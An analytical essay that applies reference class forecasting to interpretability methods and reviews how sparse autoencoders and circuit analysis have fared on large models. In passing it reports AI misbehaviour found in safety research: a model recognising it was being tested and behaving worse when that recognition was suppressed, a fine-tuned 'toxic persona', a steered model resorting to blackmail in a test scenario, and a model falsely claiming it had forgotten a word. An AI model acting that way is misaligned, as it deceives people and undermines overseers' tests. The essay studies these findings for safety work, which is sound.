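Construction shows why the external approach can help. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Suppose ten such problems could each occur independently with a 7% chance. A planner who considers them one at a time sees ten unlikely events, but the chance that at least one happens is 52%. A planner who instead asks how long similar buildings took doesn't need to identify the problems.

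Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step procedure:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Estimate how outcomes vary within it.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such intuitive estimates predict outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further if such estimates predict poorly.

They admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg later adapted the idea for large construction projects under the name "reference class forecasting". Dams have cost on average 96% more than planned, so a government that expects to pay $1 billion for a dam should budget for nearly $2 billion, even if its engineers have good reasons to think this dam is different.

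In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method. Most comparisons found that it improved forecasts, though a study of Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for it. Another study found that it outperformed other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. In a study of Turkish public buildings, it gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but other methods did better afterwards. Researchers have been running sparse dictionaries on large models for over two years, so direct evidence about them should carry considerable weight alongside any base rate.

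Kahneman and Tversky noted that some questions, such as when researchers will find a cure for leukaemia, have few useful precedents. They suggested that rephrasing a question can sometimes make cases comparable. The costs of two new products may have little in common, but a forecaster can compare the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets. The three standards make explanation methods comparable in a similar way. If-then rules and heat maps look nothing alike, but we can ask whether labs use either of them on frontier models.

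### Scores for the four methods

The scores below are for frontier models as of December 2026, and they follow from the four histories.

| Method | In use | Better than baselines | Faithful account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | No | No (yes on small networks) | No |
| Saliency maps | Heat maps no, J-lens arguably yes | Heat maps no, J-lens unsettled | No |
| LIME and SHAP | No | No (mixed on smaller models) | No |
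| Probing | Yes | Yes, at equal cost | No |
| **Successes** | **1 or 2** | **1 or 2** | **0** |

The J-lens is the hardest to score. Someone who used heat maps in 2018 would hardly have recognised it, so counting it as a success for saliency maps is generous.

### From four cases to a probability

No successes in four cases doesn't mean that the next method has no chance. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after s successes in n cases as

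(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the true rate is p, the probability of four failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴, so four failures make low rates more believable than high ones. Averaging p over all the possible rates, with these probabilities as weights, gives

∫ p(1 − p)⁴ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁴ dp = (1/30) / (1/5) = 1/6

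or about 17%. The Jeffreys rule, (s + ½) / (n + 1), starts from an assumption that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It gives 10%.

| Successes in 4 cases | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

Four cases leave a lot of uncertainty. On Laplace's assumption, the probability that the true success rate is above p after four failures is (1 − p)⁵. This falls to 5% when p is about 45%, so the record is compatible with success rates from near zero up to roughly that level. By comparison, one study in Cantarelli and colleagues' review checked 25 road projects in Hong Kong against 863 similar ones.

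A single judgement can also change the estimate substantially. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules came close to a faithful account of some small DNA networks. Counting that as a success gives one success in four instead of none, which raises the estimate from 17% to 33% by Laplace's rule and from 10% to 30% by the Jeffreys rule.

These percentages need adjusting before they can serve as forecasts for the three propositions about 2028. The adoption proposition has a head start because a sparse dictionary has already appeared in a system card. The comparison proposition sets a harder test than the one probes passed, since a dictionary or circuit method would have to beat probes, prompting and natural-language readouts. The prediction proposition allows about two years, whereas each of the four older methods has had roughly a decade or more.

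### The choice of reference class

Sparse dictionaries belong to many reference classes, and the choice of class changes the base rate. They are post-hoc explanation methods, like all four methods in the table, but they are also tools for finding concepts in activations, and only probing closely fits that description. If probing is the only case counted, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of adoption and a 33% chance of a faithful account, which are twice the figures for the full table with one adoption success.

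Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, but *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that other interpretations of probability face it as well. In Hájek's view, probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so "17%" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that this is a post-hoc explanation method."

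*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. That limit applies here because a forecast about sparse dictionaries is an individual case.

A narrower class usually resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with a publisher estimating the sales of a new book. Other books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new book may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of them. Books of the same general type provide plenty of data, but much of it is about books nothing like the new one.

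### Three more methods

Feature visualisation, attention weights and influence functions make the class wider.

Feature visualisation tries to show what a neuron in an image network responds to by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. Mordvintsev and others introduced it in 2015, and some early pictures seemed to show neurons that detected things such as whiskers. According to AI Frontiers, pictures that researchers haven't selected are often too strange to match to any human concept. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that a network can be built to produce arbitrary visualisations that have nothing to do with how it handles ordinary photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports that a simple baseline, looking at real photographs that activate the neuron,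 works better.

Attention weights seemed to explain a model's output without a separate explanation method. In an attention step, the model takes a weighted average of the activations of several tokens, with weights that add up to 1. A large weight on "terrible" in a film review appears to show that the word mattered. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this by comparing the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and by searching for very different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights did not consistently correlate with the other measures, and many alternative weights produced similar outputs.

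For example, two tokens may end up with similar activations, such as (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9), because earlier steps often mix information between tokens. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of (2.01, 0.99). Swapping the weights gives (2.09, 0.91), which is almost the same, but the apparent explanation now highlights the other token.

The result is disputed. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each input, which doesn't show that any one trained model would produce them all. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to find alternative weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Still, attention weights show only where a step takes information from, not what the information is or what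 the rest of the network does with it.

Influence functions explain a model's output by pointing to training examples. They use gradients to estimate how the model would have changed without a given example, which avoids retraining it. The estimate is reliable for models such as regularised logistic regression, where training has a single best solution that shifts smoothly when an example is dropped. Neural networks don't meet this condition. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) notes that regularisation, a proposed remedy, does not always help.

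*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) finds that influence functions in neural networks often fail to match the effect of retraining. It finds that they closely match, roughly speaking, the effect of adjusting the finished model to forget an example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. This can still be useful for finding mislabelled examples.

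*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. Researchers still use them. For example, *LayerIF* (2025) uses them to estimate the quality of a language model's layers.

None of these methods gives a faithful account of a frontier model's computation, so the record is 0 out of 7. Laplace's rule gives 11% (1/9), and the Jeffreys rule gives 6%. The 95% upper bound falls from 45% to 31%. If none of the three counts as in use on frontier models either, the adoption record becomes 1 or 2 out of 7, and Laplace's rule gives 22% or 33%.

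But some of these methods, such as heat maps, LIME, SHAP and influence functions, were never meant to give a faithful account. A stricter class would include only methods that researchers hoped would reveal what happens inside the network: probing, feature visualisation, attention weights, and rule extraction that uses the network's internals. The count is then 0 out of 4, which again gives a base rate of 17%.

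### A sample of disappointments

The four original methods are in the sample because they disappointed people. This is a serious flaw, because a sample chosen that way can't show how often explanation methods fail. How much this matters depends on which successes were left out.

If success means giving a faithful account, probably no explanation method has succeeded. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by an OpenAI researcher who wants more work on fully understanding networks, concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available metrics. A more complete list would therefore add failures but no successes, and the estimated success rate would fall.

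For adoption, the list does leave out successes, including steering and Anthropic's natural-language readouts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses an example of steering. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Adding steering and the readouts to the seven methods makes the adoption record 3 or 4 out of 9, and Laplace's rule then gives 36% or 45%.

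The cases are also not independent. Saliency maps and SHAP both score parts of the input, and one impossibility theorem covers both kinds of method. Counting them as one case would make the original record on faithfulness 0 out of 3 and raise the Laplace's rule estimate from 17% to 20%.

Dependence between cases can also make the outlook worse. These methods may all have fallen short for the same reason, for example because no explanation short enough to read can describe a large network faithfully. The record would then provide much less evidence than seven independent trials, but if that reason also applies to sparse dictionaries and circuits, their chances are lower than any of these percentages. A forecaster who thinks the old failures had a common cause should spend more time checking whether it still applies than counting cases.

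Later methods also reuse parts of failed ones, as the J-lens does with gradients. A forecaster can count this reuse as a success for the old method or as a sign that it was replaced. The choice affects the adoption score but not the faithfulness score, because none of the successors fully accounts for the computation either.

A reasonable starting range is 10 to 20% for a faithful account and 30 to 50% for each of the easier standards. The range for beating baselines is the less certain of the two, because it depends on whether the J-lens counts and on how many methods in the wider class have been tested fairly.

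Someone more optimistic could still use these figures by applying Kahneman and Tversky's last step. Suppose a researcher impressed by recent circuit diagrams puts the chance of a faithful account at 60%, and the class average is 15%. The best estimate would be 15% if first impressions of explanation methods predicted nothing, and 60% if they predicted perfectly. With a weight of 0.2 on the impression, the estimate is 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 24%. The weight should be low because rule extraction, saliency maps, SHAP and probing all made good first impressions.

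### The argument from the track record

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used a similar record to argue for spending less on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts. Besides saliency maps, feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders, their article in AI Frontiers cites two studies of language models. In one, from 2021, the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. The other, a months-long circuit analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, gave only a partial explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that planners should assume the approach will fail.

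They also give a reason to expect more failures. They doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph without leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This reason is more informative than the list because it identifies a cause that would affect new methods as well as old ones. But it is strongest as an argument against hoping to explain everything briefly. An engineer might need to understand only one behaviour, and could use an explanation much longer than a paragraph.

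The list counts sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis as past failures, which assumes part of the answer, because their future is what is in question. Removing them changes the estimate modestly, from 14% (0 out of 5) to 20% (0 out of 3).

A bigger problem is that successes may be credited to a rival approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control the model. Probes and steering work in much the same way. If every useful technique of this kind is counted as part of a rival approach, the techniques still called "mechanistic interpretability" will naturally have a poor record. The distinction is defensible, because probes don't reverse-engineer anything. But if we draw it, the record is evidence about the prospects for faithful accounts of models, and shows very little about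 whether sparse dictionaries will be useful.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers with a different reference class of neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning, which were all unfashionable before they became central to AI. This list is biased in the opposite direction, because he chose fields that succeeded, and many unfashionable ideas stay unfashionable for good reason. He is more persuasive on past benefits. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, which shows that an explanation method can be useful without explaining the whole network. But Potts, too, says he still can't point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety.

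*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeals to the trend instead of the base rate. It reports that circuits in small, specially trained models are now orders of magnitude simpler than the best-known circuit of 2022. A base rate treats each method as an independent attempt with the same chance of success, but researchers learn from earlier failures and may be getting better. This is a fair objection, although people could have said the same when SHAP improved on LIME.

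Google DeepMind's team takes a middle position. It shares the disappointment with attempts at full reverse-engineering but doesn't rule out that they could succeed with more time. It recommends judging all interpretability work by results on concrete tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard favours methods that beat the baselines, whether or not they produce understanding. If so, the poor record on faithful accounts may be partly due to researchers' incentives, and changing those incentives could improve it.

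Even an accurate base rate doesn't determine how much to spend, because that also depends on what success is worth. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, which found that reference-class forecasts would have prevented some bad dams but also ruled out some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A 15% chance of a faithful account justifies the investment if success would be worth more than about seven times the cost. Neither Hendrycks and Hiscott nor Potts estimates what success would be worth.

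## How have sparse dictionaries fared on large models?

The first direct evidence about sparse dictionaries on large models came in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI trained them on their own commercial models. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on anything but small networks. These efforts showed that it could, but simpler methods have since outperformed the dictionaries on most tasks where researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. The dictionaries have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

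### Three concepts in two numbers

Superposition can work because directions don't have to be perpendicular to be told apart. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the network uses it to represent three concepts as directions: (1, 0) for Paris, (−0.6, 0.8) for football and (−0.6, −0.8) for rain. A passage about Paris might produce its direction at strength 5, which is (5, 0). Football at the same strength gives (−3, 4).

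An SAE has to recover the concepts from the activation alone. It works as follows:

1. Encode: for each feature, compute a strength fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where x is the activation and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned. ReLU turns negative results into zero, which switches most features off.
2. Decode: multiply each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and add up the results, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. The directions dᵢ are the dictionary.
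3. Compute the loss, |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ, for directions of length 1. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.
4. Adjust all the learned numbers to lower the loss, and repeat over a great many activations.

Suppose training has found the three correct directions, the encoder uses the same ones, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. For the Paris passage, the encoder computes 5, −3 and −3. ReLU leaves 5, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (5, 0) exactly, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.5. A passage about football in Paris, with both concepts at strength 5, has the activation (2, 4). After ReLU, the encoder gives 2, 2 and 0. It finds the right two concepts, but at strength 2 instead of 5, so the decoder returns (0.8, 1.6), a squared error of 7.2. Superposition works well only if few concepts are active at once.

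The penalty is there because different sets of strengths can give the same reconstruction. Paris at 1.2, football at 1 and rain at 1 cancel out exactly, so (5, 0) could be Paris at 5, or Paris at 6.2 with football and rain at 1 each. The second answer has a penalty of 0.82 instead of 0.5, so training favours the first. But the penalty also means the SAE can lower its loss slightly by giving Paris a strength of 4.95 instead of 5. A design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

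The loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations most sparsely are also the ones the network uses, but that is an assumption.

### The dictionaries of 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Other features responded to both discussions of a concept and instances of it, such as discussions of security flaws and code containing them. Changing a feature's strength by hand changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

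Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), which describes a TopK autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Middle | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Features in the largest dictionary | 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead features (inactive on 10 million tokens) | 65% | 7% |
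| Features still working | About 12 million | About 15 million |

OpenAI's smaller dictionary therefore had more working features. Gao and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4 it captured by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

By an older measure, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure compares the damage from using reconstructions with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, which harms a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well. The compute figure is more informative for a forecast about frontier models. The dictionary loses roughly what the model gained from the last 90% of its training compute, and that may include much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors.

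Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that enlarging the dictionary reduces error more slowly on larger models. The number of training tokens needed also grows with the number of features n, roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. An SAE's training compute is proportional to features times tokens, so it grows roughly as n^1.65, and a dictionary ten times as large takes about 45 times the compute. Even unlimited compute might not bring the error to zero, because the curves fitted much better with a constant term for error that remains at any dictionary size.

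Labs do not appear to have published a dictionary larger than 34 million features since, though they may well have trained one. They also rarely report the resources their dictionaries require. Klu (2026), a software vendor, gives figures for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two small open models. Training them took over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and the saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes, or over 20 million gigabytes. The collection has about 30 million features in total, so covering every layer of a far larger model in similar detail would be a major project.

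Less precise arithmetic can reduce the hardware needed for training. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire used it to fit a dictionary of about a million features on a single GPU, though only for models with two to three billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a small model, but larger models need more because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions.

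### When the target is known

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They expected an SAE's features to correspond to real concepts, so that a detector built from a few features would ignore accidental patterns in its training data and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The detectors read activations from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

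An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAE lost some of the information the probe needed. The test was a little harsh, because a probe that scores 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, but a good dictionary should have come close to matching it.

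Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, gave SAEs more chances to outperform other methods by collecting 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They tested whether a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, which prevents anyone from picking the SAE's wins in hindsight.

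With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which concept-like features ought to help:

- With little training data, in some runs only two examples, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain.
- With lopsided data, where as few as 5% of examples were positive, it brought none either.
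- With up to half the training labels flipped at random, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.
- On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text translated into another language, SAE probes often generalised worse.

SAE probes looked better when they could use every token of a prompt instead of only the last. Much of that advantage disappeared once Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes do the same.

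Sparse dictionaries have done no better at controlling models than at classifying their inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, examines CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that tests ways of making an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reply in a chosen language. The score, out of 100, combines whether the reply is in the right language with whether it is relevant. One method, which adds the difference between average activations for different languages to the model's activations, scored 84.5. The same method with SAE features scored 42.3, below the 67.7 for asking for the language in the prompt.

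Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to the dictionary. SAEs were available at only five layers, and the final comparison used layer 20 for the plain difference and layer 25 for the SAE. The result therefore compares two complete procedures. Users still care about that comparison, and doing worse than a prompt is a poor result for a method that takes so much more work.

Templeton and colleagues found the reverse in 2024 with steering directions built from only one or a few prompts. In most of their cases, these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where an SAE feature succeeded. An SAE may be the better choice for steering when someone has only a couple of examples and no time to collect more, though Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage for classification.

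### Dictionaries of random networks

Researchers usually judge a feature by how well a short description predicts when the feature is active. An AI model writes the description from example texts, then uses it to try to pick out the tokens in new texts that activate the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test from the 2018 saliency-map study to this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights.

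Features from the random copies scored clearly lower than those from the trained network on the smallest model, but similarly on the largest, so the check became worse at distinguishing trained networks from random ones as the models grew. One likely reason is that a random network still carries information about the current token, and a feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe. In later layers, features of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract concepts should, but those of the random networks did not. This suggests that SAEs do detect something learned in training, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

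*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one baseline the dictionary directions stay fixed at their random starting values, and in another they can move only slightly from them. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on activations from real language models. Higher scores are better.

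| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something meaningful. But if full training adds so little to these scores, high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

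Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, made by summing about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is a particular problem for safety work, because a model's most dangerous behaviour may depend on concepts that seldom come up.

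The benchmarks also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, and found that SAEs could score worse on two of its measures the longer they trained. Chanin also compared four similar SAEs, each trained three times from different random starts. Only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference between designs, and on several others a different SAE scored best in each set of runs. The most reliable test used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. The evidence that SAEs perform worse than probes is therefore stronger than the evidence for most claims that one SAE design is better than another.

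### Features that don't recur

If a dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, retraining the dictionary should produce much the same list. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that mattered most to a model's predictions were often the least likely to reappear. In five of ten models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

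They traced this to a few very large values that make activations vary mostly along one direction. TopK has no penalty on strengths, so each run can rebuild that direction from a different mixture of features. The other parts of those features cancel, as with Paris, football and rain in the example above. Adding a penalty raised the share of important features that recurred in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%.

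The same direction inflates the reconstruction score. SAEs for one Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top features then recurred. The problem seems to depend more on the model's design than its size, since it was severe in tiny GPT-2 and absent from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With the remedy, replacing a model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions up to 44% less, and the error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 34%. But across the whole dictionary, between a third and just over half of the features still failed to recur.

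Even a stable dictionary would leave some ambiguity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs with the same dictionary can reconstruct activations equally well but activate different features for the same input. The paper's modified TopK design is more stable and has lower reconstruction error.

### Finding what nobody labelled

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to judging SAEs by the DeepMind result. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe. In his view, the test instead measured whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts. One of the post's co-authors replied that a narrow loss to the probe would have been acceptable, but that the wide gap suggested the SAE had missed the concept. The co-author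 also thought that most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

An SAE needs no labels, unlike a probe, so it can reveal features that researchers might not have thought to build a probe for. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet included a small example. When asked to forget a word, the model replied that it had, although its design makes forgetting impossible. The researchers looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they increased its strength, the model produced the word and responded that it couldn't forget it.

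In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to study why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow field had made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning and found one for a "toxic persona". They could produce the misbehaviour by strengthening this feature and reduce it by weakening the feature.

SAEs are also good at exposing flaws in data. In an early version of their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probes too, so the published comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

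Sparse dictionaries need to be compared with baselines for discovery as well as for classification, though, and simpler methods have often matched them at both. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Marks himself notes that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline in a blind audit of a model with a hidden flaw.

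Marks sees more value in another use, removing an unwanted influence when no data isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If nearly all the doctors in the training data are men, a probe trained on that data can't separate gender from profession. A person reading feature descriptions can still pick out the gender features and delete them. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it had seemed, but he still thinks the argument holds for harder cases.

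### In Anthropic's assessments

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe in the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* how the company uses SAEs in safety work. Researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying, then look for active features that suggest a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and, later, Claude Mythos Preview both report such work, so sparse dictionaries already meet the adoption standard.

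SAEs are unwieldy to work with because they give a separate list of features for every token. A 2,000-token reply with 100 active features per token produces 200,000 entries, many of which concern syntax or word choice. Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, which reduces the list to about 100 entries.

In one example, a small Qwen model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concern digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerns wrong answers to number puzzles.

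They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge both kinds of SAE. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. Given only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. An auditor would want the averaged features to find the interesting turns and the ordinary ones for the details.

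A feature that looks relevant may not affect the model's behaviour. In the May edition, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give the example of two features for the colour green, both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect because it mainly feeds into the colour codes that web pages use. These features come from a circuit-analysis tool related to the SAE, but SAE features get their labels in the same way.

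Goel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the influential feature in each of ten groups of similar features. They scored its rankings from 0 (influential feature always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would average 0.5. With the standard descriptions it scored 0.446, barely better than chance. Adding information about which later features each one feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The same information helped the team choose among several features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of them, when strengthened, made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

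### Which of the four failures applies?

Cost has not stopped researchers from training sparse dictionaries on large models, but it limits how much of a model the dictionaries cover. Each of the two landmark dictionaries of 2024 describes a single layer. The number of features is a bigger obstacle for human readers. Checking Claude 3 Sonnet's 12 million working features at ten seconds each, without a break, would take one person nearly four years. In practice, researchers read only the features that are active in a suspicious transcript and let AI systems label the rest. This suits an investigation but can't establish that a model contains nothing dangerous.

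Sparse dictionaries have their worst record on faithfulness. The GPT-4 dictionary lost a large part of what the model could do, many features change from one training run to the next, and the usual descriptions hardly predict which features matter. Successful steering doesn't establish faithfulness either, because an edit can work by a route that the model had not been using. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose activation has three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. One input gives (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and another gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. A researcher studying the direction (1, 1, 0) copies that part of the first activation into the second, which becomes (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1 as hoped. But the edit raised the output through the second number, which is normally zero for both inputs, while the original difference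 between their outputs came entirely from the third.

Whether an SAE is redundant depends on the task. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe, or with plain activation directions if the aim is control. They see a stronger case for an SAE when one dictionary can help answer many questions or reveal something unexpected, though natural-language readouts and plain neurons are now competing methods even for these uses.

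## How has circuit analysis fared on large models?

A sparse dictionary lists the concepts active in a model but doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit analysis tries to trace those steps. Researchers first used it on small models, where they could test every component in turn, and have since applied it to a commercial model.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The basic tool is activation patching, which copies part of a model's activations from one prompt into its run on another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a variant of it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. They studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They wanted to know which attention heads were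 responsible. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way, and GPT-2 small has 144 in total. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a measure. Here it is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.
2. Write a second prompt without the crucial information, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names.
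3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the second prompt. If the measure changes a lot, the head matters.
4. Repeat this for every head, then look for the earlier heads that feed the important ones.
5. Replace the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, and check whether the remaining heads can still do the task.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others make later heads pay less attention to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, the measure was still 87% of its original value.

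Removing the heads that copy the name lowered the model's measured performance by only 5%, instead of ruining it, because backup heads took over. Backups make circuits hard to find. Suppose two components both compute the right answer and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A circuit containing just one of them would also pass step 5, although it leaves out half of the mechanism.

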